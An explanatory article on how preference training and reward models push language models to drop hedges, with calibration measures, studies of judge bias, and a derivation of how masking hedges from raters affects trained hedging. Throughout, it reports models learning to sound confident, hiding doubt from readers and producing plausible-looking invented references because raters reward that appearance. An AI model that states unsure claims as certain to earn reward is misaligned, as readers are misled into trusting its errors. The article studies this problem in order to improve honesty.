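# Hiding hedges from raters or rewarding calibrated ones: how to train language models to express uncertainty

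## What are hedges, raters and calibration, and what is the disagreement?

Many people look things up using large language models, which are programs that generate text, and some of the answers are wrong. Readers can tell what to check when an answer expresses doubt in the right places, but they may trust all of it when it expresses none. Whether a model expresses doubt depends a good deal on how its developers train it. Much of that training relies on people judging which answer is better, and they tend to mark down answers that admit doubt. One remedy is to hide the expressions of doubt from the people who judge. Other remedies keep them visible to the training process and reward the model for doubting the right claims.

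### Hedges, strengtheners and plain statements

A hedge is a word or phrase that expresses doubt about a claim, such as "probably" or "I am not sure". A strengthener expresses certainty, and a plain statement has neither. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) calls hedges "weakeners" and illustrates all three with answers to a question about the capital of Mauritania. The plain answer is "It's Nouakchott," the strengthened one is "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott," and the hedged one is "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott."

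Each version makes the same true claim, but readers treat them differently. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants the openings of answers to hard trivia questions, without the answers themselves, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants said they would rely on answers that opened with strengtheners nearly 90% of the time, and on those with plain openings about as often. When they saw a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The group was small and entirely in the United States, and participants disagreed about phrases between certainty and doubt. Still, the result for plain openings shows that a model can sound sure just by dropping its hedges.

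### How raters' choices change a model

Developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to shape a model's behaviour with people's opinions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to them. Finally, they optimise the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

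A rater is a person, or a model standing in for one, who compares answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for later work. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, and contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

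The reward model turns these choices into a score for any answer, including answers no rater has read. In its most common form, the Bradley-Terry model, each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The reward model predicts which of two answers raters will choose using only the difference between the answers' scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance, and if one answer scores 1 point higher, raters should choose it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers that are identical except for one hedge, and choose the plain version 60% of the time. To fit those choices, the reward model learns to deduct ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41, for a hedge, even if no rater disliked hedges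 very much.

The score is a single number for the whole answer, including its content, tone and hedges, so it doesn't show which words raised or lowered it.

In the last step the model in training, known as the policy, writes answers to a further set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without some restraint this tends to go wrong, because the scores are only reliable for text like the text that raters judged. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, expected unconstrained optimisation to produce incoherent text. They therefore kept the starting model as a fixed point of comparison, the reference model, and trained the policy on a modified reward:

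R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy assigns to that answer, and π_ref(y|x) the probability that the reference model assigns to it. If the policy makes an answer ten times as likely as the reference model does, its reward falls by 2.3β. This deduction is called the KL penalty because the log-ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started, which limits how much it can change to increase reward.

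This objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. For example, say the reference model writes the hedged and plain versions of an answer equally often, and the hedged version carries the 0.41 deduction. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes the hedged version 40% of the time, which matches the raters' own split. With β at 0.5 the share is 31%, and with β at 0.1 it is under 2%. Real training only approximates the optimum, but a mild preference among raters can still lead the model to write the plain version almost every time.

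Raters can also reward hedging too much, rather than too little. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward "epistemic humility", and suspected that this was partly why their model hedged on simple questions. When they asked it what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. They picked this example by hand and did not count such cases.

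Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, typically giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, coding and other tasks with checkable results, and Lambert notes that many of them drop the KL penalty when they do. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and that admitting ignorance earns no more than an error. This training therefore encourages a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

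### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives ten answers at 70% confidence, about seven should be right. Linguistic calibration is the same property for confidence expressed in words such as "probably". It is harder to measure because these words have no fixed numerical value.

The table has invented figures for three models. Each answers the same 20 questions and gets 13 right.

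| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 70% | 10 | 7 | 0 | 2.10 |
| Uneven | 90% | 10 | 6 | 0.30 | 3.30 |
| Constant | 65% | 20 | 13 | 0 | 4.55 |
| Discerning | 90% | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Discerning | 40% | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2.40 |

The uneven model is calibrated at 70% and badly overconfident at 90%. Two measures quantify this, and lower is better for both.

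The Brier score is the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. At 70% confidence, a right answer scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a wrong one scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Seven right answers and three wrong ones add up to 2.10. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so six right answers and four wrong ones add up to 3.30. The average over all 20 answers is 5.40/20 = 0.27. This is worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by giving 50% confidence every time, which would have conveyed no information about which answers were right.

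To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group answers of similar confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers. Damani and colleagues use ten groups. For the uneven model, ECE is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.15.

The constant model states 65% confidence for every answer. Since 13 of its 20 answers are right, its ECE is exactly zero, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. The discerning model also has an ECE of zero, but its confidence separates answers that are usually right from those that are usually wrong. The Brier score reflects this difference, at 0.23 for the constant model and 0.165 for the discerning one. Any method meant to improve calibration must therefore also be tested on whether confidence is higher for right answers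 than for wrong ones.

One real example comes close to the constant model. Damani and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that works from a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model's answers to multi-step factual questions were right. The probe's ECE was 0.10, against 0.37 for the model's own stated confidence. Yet its AUROC, the chance that it gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.55, where coin-flipping gives 0.50. The model was right 63% of the time, and stating 63% confidence for every question would have given a Brier score of about 0.23, compared with the probe's 0.24.

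### Masking

Masking means removing or neutralising expressions of confidence and doubt before anyone judges an answer. Suppose a model writes:

> I think the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879, and the engineer was probably Thomas Bouch.

The rater sees:

> The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879, and the engineer was Thomas Bouch.

The rater judges the second text, and training applies the resulting reward to the first. Users of the finished model still see the hedges in its answers. A reward that depends only on the answer without its hedges is called a masked reward. If the model had named the wrong engineer, the rater would have marked the answer down by the same amount whether the model had written "probably" or "certainly".

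### The disagreement

The case for masking starts from the finding that raters and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. Zhou and colleagues found this, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) found it again in more recent reward models. If two policies have identical knowledge, but one writes "probably" wherever it is unsure and the other states every claim without qualification, the second tends to earn more reward on the answers where the first hedges, including those where the reader most needed a warning. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on this effect, even treats invented references as learned behaviour, arguing that models produce text that looks like knowledge because raters reward that appearance.

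The pumpkin case suggests that better instructions to raters may not solve the problem. Whether raters like or dislike humility, they reward a manner of speaking, often without being able to tell whether the doubt was warranted. The harm goes beyond style, because readers take an unhedged statement as a confident one. If the hedges are hidden, raters can judge only the claims, and the model loses no reward for expressing doubt.

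Opponents of masking can accept all of this and still object that masking doesn't reward honest doubt. The reward for an answer can be written as c + h, where c depends on the content and h on the hedge. When raters dislike doubt, a hedge makes h negative whether the claim is true or false. Masking sets h to zero. To reward honest doubt, h would have to be positive when a hedged claim is false and negative when it is true. Under a masked reward, a policy that hedges everything, one that hedges nothing and one that hedges exactly its false claims all earn the same if they make the same claims.

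*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) makes the equivalent point about rewards for correctness alone. Such a reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so it never penalises misstating it and favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. That result concerns explicit confidence scores, but a masked reward is also independent of expressed confidence.

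Hedges that nobody has trained to be accurate can also do harm. In a further experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants played 50 rounds with an imaginary assistant and learned after each round whether they had been right to rely on it. For one group, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but carried strengtheners. That group averaged 86% on the calibrated rounds, compared with 98% in a group whose assistant had begun by hedging correct answers. The group that saw confident errors also relied on hedged answers somewhat more often than the control group did, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. Readers who have seen confident errors seem to become less able to use hedges too.

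Raters who can see a model's hedges can penalize it for honestly expressing uncertainty. Hiding the hedges prevents this, but it also means that raters can't reward honest hedging. How much this lack of reward matters depends on how well the model hedged before training, because training with hidden hedges gives it no incentive to hedge better.

Researchers have proposed several ways to provide the missing incentive. A model can state its confidence as a number, which a program scores against an answer key using a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. For doubt expressed in words, the reward can depend on how accurately a reader forecasts the truth after reading the answer. A combined design shows raters the answer with its hedges masked and uses a separate calibration reward for the hedges. Where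 no answer key exists, the reward can depend on how well the doubt in an answer reflects the model's consistency over repeated attempts. This method aims for faithful uncertainty, which means that the doubt a model expresses matches its internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right.

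## Why would anyone hide hedges from raters?

Hiding hedges is worthwhile only if judges mark answers down for the doubt itself rather than for the mistakes that tend to come with it. The earliest evidence comes from records of raters' choices, which can't separate these two causes. Later experiments come closer to separating them by giving a judge the same answer with and without a hedge.

### What raters' choices show

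Zhou and colleagues searched four public collections of preference data for hedges, which express doubt, and strengtheners, which express certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. When the two texts in a pair differed in tone, raters favored plain texts most and hedged texts least. They chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones, and hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones.

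The effect is small. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so these rates mean that a text with a hedge lost about 53% of the time. If a dislike of hedges explained the whole difference, it would correspond to a deduction of roughly 0.12 on the Bradley-Terry scale. With β at 0.1, that deduction would still cut the optimal share of hedged answers to 24% for a policy that starts out hedging half the time.

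An actual reward model deducted far more. Zhou and colleagues tested one from OpenAssistant, an open-source project whose developers had trained it on these collections. They asked for the capitals of various countries and began the responses with 30 different openings that language models commonly write. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89 gap between plain and hedged predicts that raters would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time. The raters' recorded choices show no preference nearly that strong. The test covered only one kind of question and very short responses, so the gap may differ for other text.

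The same study looked for the effect in finished language models. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, the models trained with RLHF produced more strengtheners than hedges, while the base models produced more hedges than strengtheners. So did a GPT-3 model trained only on example answers. This suggests that the shift happens during RLHF, although the companies' training stages also differed in other ways.

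### Are raters reacting to doubt or to error?

Raters might reject hedged texts simply because those texts contain more mistakes. Zhou and colleagues' own figures make this plausible. The team gave multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from 2023, mostly with prompts that asked for some expression of certainty. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time, compared with only 32% for answers with hedges.

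A difference in accuracy that large could explain the whole pattern in the preference data. Consider a rater who has an answer key, ignores tone, and compares a strengthened answer with a hedged one. If the two answers are right independently of each other, only the strengthened answer is right in 0.53 × 0.68 = 36% of pairs, and only the hedged answer is right in 0.47 × 0.32 = 15%. If the rater chooses at random in the remaining pairs, they prefer the strengthened answer about 60% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the accuracy figures come from different texts than the preference data, but it shows that fair raters could appear biased against doubt, even more so than the raters Zhou and colleagues studied.

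Even when raters are fair, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to penalize hedges. It can't check every claim, so it relies partly on whatever features predict those choices. If hedged texts lose more often because they contain more errors, the reward model will tend to score hedged answers lower, including correct ones. The case for masking therefore depends on whether reward models or other judges score the same claim lower when it is hedged, which researchers can test directly.

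### The same answer with and without a hedge

*One Bias After Another* reports such a test on five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used and one that led a public leaderboard. Each candidate answer came in two forms, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The questions came from four benchmarks covering school mathematics, academic subjects, factual knowledge and general reasoning.

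Under the study's standard, a good reward model may penalize a hedge on a right answer. It should score a plain right answer at least as high as a hedged right answer, a hedged right answer above a hedged wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one. In the table, the first results column gives the range over the four benchmarks and the second gives their simple average.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
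|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 27–39% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 6–63% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1–10% | 46% | 27.1 points |

Adding a hedge to the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Skywork Llama 8B, which topped the leaderboard, picked the right answer over a wrong one roughly 73% of the time when neither was hedged. Hedging the right answer lowered this to 46%, which is worse than guessing. The OpenAssistant model appears to be the least biased, but it was close to guessing even without hedges, so it had little accuracy to lose.

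All five models generally scored the same wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. This comparison matters most for honesty, because the hedge would have warned the reader. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the unhedged version scored higher more than half the time.

The exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time. When that model ranked the plain answers correctly, it scored the plain right answer above the hedged one 85% of the time, but when it ranked them wrongly, it did so only 24% of the time. A reward model can therefore be somewhat selective about which hedges it penalizes. The three Skywork models showed little of this selectivity, and scored the plain version higher at least 79% of the time even on questions they got wrong. Leng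 and colleagues had earlier found that reward models seem to have a similar bias when answers include stated confidence scores.

The answer is worded identically in these comparisons, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the result. But if hedged answers are usually wrong more often, a reward model that can't verify the capital of Mauritania could reasonably treat "I'm not sure" as evidence that the answer is wrong. Lowering the score would then be a sensible guess about the truth, though training on that score would still be harmful.

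One way to rule this out is to give the judge the right answer, as *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) did with language models as judges. Its benchmark, EMBER, includes 2,000 answers to trivia and search questions, and the judge decides whether each one is correct using a reference answer. The researchers added common hedges and strengtheners to the answers without changing the claims, and people then checked and corrected the edits.

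Some judges still marked correct answers wrong when they were hedged. On correct answers written by GPT-4, adding a hedge lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 92.7% to 73.7%, and that of the small Llama 3 8B from 95.0% to 47.8%. Larger judges were generally steadier. Llama 3 70B lost only 3 points, and GPT-4-turbo was slightly more accurate on hedged answers than on plain ones. The judges always had the reference answer, so they didn't need to treat a hedge as a clue.

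In another EMBER task, which is closer to how developers collect preferences, the judge sees a right and a wrong response to an instruction, with no reference answer. When the right response carried a hedge and the wrong one was plain, all five judges became less accurate. GPT-4-turbo, the exception on the first task, dropped from 92.9% to 86.3%, and GPT-4o from 93.3% to 88.3%. Hedges can also reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as judge, GPT-4o's responses beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses.

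These judges date from 2023 and 2024, but newer models still have the problem, even though the trend with size might suggest it was disappearing. *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used six language models to review 504 papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Another model, Claude Opus 5, rewrote each paper in a more confident style and in a more cautious one. Each of the six reviewers scored the confident version higher 1.3 to 7 times as often as it did the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the strongest preference, would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version.

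Those rewrites changed hedges and strengtheners together. To test hedges alone, the researchers used word lists and simple rules to insert them into the confident versions. This raised the hedge rate from 0.7 to 7 per thousand words and left the strengtheners in place. They tested three of the reviewers, and scores fell for all three. Sonnet 4.6 scored the hedged version lower for 39% of papers and higher for 6%, compared with 23% and 7% for GPT-5.5 and 40% and 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the remaining papers got the same score twice, and GPT-5.5 gave tied scores to 70% of all papers.

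Strengtheners did not reliably raise scores. Removing them from the confident versions made a significant difference only for Sonnet 4.6, and adding them to the cautious versions lowered scores from all three reviewers. Raters in the older preference data also penalised hedges without rewarding strengtheners.

Holding content fixed is harder in a research paper than in a one-line answer, because a hedge in a paper often limits the claim itself. A method that "may" improve results is a weaker contribution than one that does. In one published example of a cautious rewrite, "We therefore evaluate" became "We therefore attempt to assess", which a strict reviewer could fairly count as a smaller achievement. The cautious versions also scored lowest of all the rewrites on an automatic check of factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1, although the hedges themselves caused part of the shortfall. Some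 of the marks the cautious versions lost may therefore be a reasonable response to weaker claims.

People also write "I think" to be polite or to soften a sentence, not to express doubt, and judges penalise that too. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven language models score answers to job-interview questions. Each answer had a confident version and a hedged version with matching content, and the researchers chose hedges that would not suggest a lack of knowledge. The confident answers averaged 3.276 on a five-point rubric, while the hedged ones averaged 2.610, about 20% lower. The judges' explanations often gave a reason other than hedging. They cited missing detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones, although both versions were supposed to contain the same details.

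Politeness hedges are the easiest to justify hiding, because doing so removes an unfair penalty without depriving the rater of information about what the writer knows. They also make the evidence harder to interpret, because a judge that marks down "I think" in a job interview may be reacting to a style of speech. This doesn't show how it would treat a specific, well-founded warning about one claim.

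### Do human raters do the same?

There is less evidence about people, and it is more mixed. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* also had nine people judge answers to 100 questions against a reference. The answers were plain, strengthened or hedged, and three people judged each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Hedges hardly affected people who had the right answer in front of them, although they did affect several language models under these conditions.

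RLHF raters rarely work like that. They usually have no answer key, and they judge overall quality, not just correctness. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied conditions closer to these in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things, with hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty. One group of crowdworkers then rated overall quality, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive each text was.

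Texts that seemed more assertive got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since good answers may also sound more assured. The error markings are better evidence. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without a tone instruction, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

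This suggests that tone affects what human raters believe to be true. But the study can't show how much of the effect comes from hedges, because the instructions changed what the models wrote as well as how they wrote it. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction, and the researchers left these out of their main comparison of errors. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model's cautious version said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin. Any rater would mark that down, and removing the hedges would not make it a good answer.

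Together, the two studies suggest that tone influences human raters most when they can't easily check the facts, which is also when a model's doubt is most likely to be useful. If people miss more errors in text that sounds sure, though, they might examine a masked answer less closely than the original. Neither study tested this, but it means hiding hedges from people may not be as neutral as hiding them from a reward model.

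The case for hiding hedges is therefore strongest for reward models and model judges, where several experiments changed only the hedge and most found a penalty. For people, the preference data show a small effect that differences in accuracy could explain, and the test with reference answers shows almost none. The study of assertiveness shows a clear effect of tone but doesn't isolate the hedges. Developers who train on human preferences nearly always do so through a reward model, which can penalize the policy for hedging even if the human raters are fair.

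### What do readers lose when hedges disappear?

Zhou and colleagues' experiments indicate that readers make heavy use of expressed doubt, which makes a bias against it matter more. In the 50-round game with an imaginary assistant, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored zero if they chose to look the answer up. Half the answers were wrong, and the questions asked for capitals that few people know. Anyone who relied on every answer, or on none, would have finished with zero. A participant without outside knowledge could do better only by paying attention to the assistant's hedges and strengtheners.

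When these matched the truth, participants learned to use them almost perfectly. In the early rounds, they relied on 94% of strengthened answers and 7% of hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% and 1%. Over the whole game, they made the right decision 97% of the time.

Confident errors did the lasting damage. Participants who saw them early relied on those wrong answers 73% of the time and made the right decision in 76% of the misleading rounds. Participants who saw needless hedges on right answers did worse at first, making the right decision in 66% of the misleading rounds, but they recovered completely.

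The game makes hedges look more valuable than they are in ordinary use, because the assistant's signals were perfect for most of it. In the same study, almost a third of the hedged answers from real models were right. Each group also had only 25 people, after the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to filter out careless participants. The harmful answers in the game contained strengtheners, while a model that has only lost its hedges makes plain statements. The game is still relevant to such a model because people were found to rely on plain statements about as often as on strengthened ones.

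There is other evidence that people read plain statements as fairly confident. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated the confidence of sample sentences from 0 to 100. They rated a plain claim about where two people first met between 70 and 85, a claim that began "I'm positive" between 85 and 95, and a sentence with "If I recall correctly, it might have been" between 45 and 65, though these are single examples. People also tend to agree about how certain an answer sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), annotators sorted model answers into weak, moderate and strong certainty, and on average they matched the agreed category between 79% and 93% of the time.

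Whether hedges help readers depends on where they fall. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with people who worked with an AI partner and decided whether to accept its contributions. In one condition, the researchers used the right answers to put hedges on exactly the 36 contributions that were wrong. Acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct contributions did not change significantly. In another condition, the hedges followed the AI system's own measured uncertainty and fell on 29 wrong contributions and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the flagged errors fell from 57% to 41%, and acceptance of correct contributions fell by a similar amount, 18 points, but neither drop was statistically significant. The study had so few contributions that it could easily have missed a real benefit, but hedges based on the system's own uncertainty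 did not clearly help people tell its errors from its correct contributions.

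## What happens to a model's hedging when the reward cannot see it?

When masking hides hedges from the reward, the best possible policy under the standard training objective hedges each claim exactly as often as the reference model did, whether that model hedged well or badly.

### The derivation

Split each answer into its content c, meaning the claims it makes, and its hedging h, meaning the words of doubt around them. In the Tay Bridge example, c is the date and the engineer's name, and h is "I think" and "probably". The reference model's probability for the whole answer is then a product of two parts:

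π_ref(c, h | x) = π_ref(c | x) · π_ref(h | c, x)

Under masking, the reward depends on the prompt and the content only, so it is r(x, c). Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(c, h | x) = π_ref(c | x) · π_ref(h | c, x) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(x)

To find how often the optimal policy makes a given set of claims, add up the probabilities over every way of hedging them. The terms π_ref(h | c, x) sum to one, which leaves

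π*(c | x) = π_ref(c | x) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(x)

Dividing the first of these results by the second gives the policy's hedging for given content:

π*(h | c, x) = π_ref(h | c, x)

The reward, β and Z(x) all cancel, so training changes which claims the policy makes but not how it hedges each one. Neither better raters nor a different positive β would change this.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimal policy by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, which gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. Two versions of an answer that differ only in their hedges have the same masked reward, so training adds the same amount to both log-probabilities and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

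*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) offers another way to understand the result. It treats the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. A masked reward is evidence about content alone, so the hedged and plain versions of a claim keep the same relative probabilities as under the reference model.

The result covers both RLHF and RLVR, as long as training includes the KL penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the two share the same objective and differ only in where the reward comes from. The usual penalty averages over the policy's own answers, but the result also holds for the "forward" version, which averages over the reference model's answers. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for this version as β · π_ref / (λ − r), where λ is a constant.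 This again multiplies the reference probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so the hedged and plain versions of a claim keep their ratio.

### What masking saves

Suppose raters can see hedges and the reward model deducts 1 point for each hedged answer, with β at 0.5. The odds of hedging any given claim are then multiplied by exp(−1/0.5), or about 0.135. A policy that initially hedged half the time ends up hedging about 12% of the time, compared with 50% under masking.

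A model that can partly detect which of its claims are likely to be wrong will hedge some claims more than others. The table shows the same penalty applied to three kinds of claim.

| Claims on which the reference model is | Hedged before training | Hedged after training, hedges visible | Hedged after training, hedges masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually unsure | 80% | 35% | 80% |
| Sometimes unsure | 50% | 12% | 50% |
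| Usually sure | 20% | 3% | 20% |

The visible penalty keeps the claims in the same order, but readers get no warning on about two-thirds of the claims that most need one. Masking prevents this loss, and it also prevents excessive hedging when raters favor hedges. Without masking, a 1-point reward for hedges would raise the 50% hedging rate to 88%.

But masking preserves bad hedging habits just as well as good ones. If the reference model hedges half its claims at random, or never hedges, the trained policy will do the same.

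### Accuracy moves and the hedges stay

Even if the reference model hedges well, the trained policy can be miscalibrated, because training changes how often the policy is right. For example, a type of question might have one right and one wrong answer. The reference model gives the right answer 40% of the time and hedges 20% of those answers. It gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and hedges 60% of those answers.

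In the next two cases, the model is trained with masked hedges and β at 0.5. Raters score the right answer 1 point higher in the first case and the wrong answer 1 point higher in the second, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds more plausible.

| | Reference model | Raters prefer the right answer | Raters prefer the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 40% | 83% | 8% |
| Answers that carry a hedge | 44% | 27% | 57% |
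| Hedged answers that are right | 18% | 62% | 3% |
| Plain answers that are right | 57% | 91% | 15% |

In both cases, the policy still hedges the right answer 20% of the time and the wrong one 60% of the time, as the derivation implies. The overall share of hedged answers changes only because the proportion of right answers changes.

However, a hedge now means something very different. A reader who learned from the reference model that "I'm not sure" signals an answer with an 18% chance of being right would be far too suspicious of the improved policy's hedged answers, which are right 62% of the time. The problem would be more dangerous if raters preferred the wrong answer, because plain answers would then be right only 15% of the time, down from 57%, and nothing in their wording would show the drop.

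Hedges still help a reader decide which answers to check first, even though they no longer indicate how likely each answer is to be right. In all three columns, the odds that a plain answer is right are six times the odds that a hedged one is. This exact ratio depends on having a single type of question with two possible answers. Across many types, training can raise accuracy on some and lower it on others, and hedges can then become a worse guide to which answers to check first.

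Masked training may also lead the policy to make claims that the reference model rarely made. The policy then hedges those claims as the reference model did. If the reference model tended to hedge answers it gave low probability, the trained policy will keep hedging them after they have become its usual, and perhaps correct, answers.

### When the result fails

The derivation describes the best policy under one objective. Real training often uses a different objective, or stops before it reaches the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* points out that common algorithms optimise only approximations of the objective.

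Without a KL penalty, the objective no longer favours the reference model's hedging, so the model's hedging after training depends on its starting point and the details of the algorithm.

Those details can matter a lot. Take a policy with only three possible answers: the right answer stated plainly (35%), the right answer with a hedge (15%) and a wrong answer (50%). The reward is 1 for either right version and 0 for the wrong one. The policy has one adjustable score per answer, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of those scores. Each small step of gradient ascent then changes an answer's score in proportion to

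p(answer) · (reward of answer − average reward)

The hedged and plain versions of the right answer earn the same reward, but the plain one is more common, so its score rises faster. The share of right answers that carry a hedge starts at 30%, then falls to about 18% by the time the policy is right 90% of the time and about 7% at 99% accuracy. If the hedged version had been more common, the plain version's share would have fallen instead.

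A reward that does not depend on hedging can still amplify whichever hedging habit the model already has. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure to settle on few outcomes. On this view, a KL penalty only opposes that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully to prevent collapse.

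A KL penalty may do little to preserve hedges that are masked from the reward. The total KL divergence is the divergence in content plus the average divergence in hedging for given content. Under masking, any change in hedging adds to the hedging term without raising the reward, but the added penalty can be tiny. A policy that starts out hedging half the time and drops every hedge incurs a penalty of β × ln 2, where β is the penalty weight. This is 0.35 points when β is 0.5, but only 0.007 points when β is 0.01.

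When the reference model seldom hedges, the penalty is also smaller for dropping hedges than for adding them. If the reference model hedges 20% of the time, the penalty is 0.22β for never hedging and 1.61β, about seven times as much, for always hedging. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of how to stabilise reinforcement learning for language models, identifies the same weakness in general terms. The standard penalty discourages a policy from writing text that the reference model would be unlikely to write, but it does little to stop the policy from abandoning some of the text that the reference model would write.

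Optimisation is incomplete because a language model does not have a separate adjustable score for every answer. The same parameters produce its claims and its hedges, so an update meant to improve one can change the other. This matters especially for hedges at the start of an answer, because the model writes "I'm not sure" before it makes a claim.

In the example with the 40% accurate reference model, plain openings lead to the right answer 57% of the time and hedged openings only 18% of the time. Suppose that early in training the policy changes only how often it uses each kind of opening, not which claims follow. With 1 point for a right answer and β at 0.5, it does best by cutting hedged openings from 44% to about 27%. Accuracy rises only from 40% to 47%, and the share of wrong answers with a hedge falls from 60% to 41%.

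Nobody penalised hedges here. The policy hedged less because hedges tended to come before errors, so it could get more reward by avoiding them. If training ran to completion, the policy would learn to give the right answer more often, and the share of wrong answers it hedges would return to 60%. If training stops early, that share may stay lower, and the policy would then warn readers about fewer of its errors.

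A model may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with toy policies that choose each token based only on the previous one. For all eight randomly generated starting models, the share of valid outputs approached 100% while the variety of outputs collapsed. Policies of the same kind could come much closer to the target distribution, but the best fit by forward KL divergence produced valid output only 43% of the time. These policies are far simpler than a language model, so the results show that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

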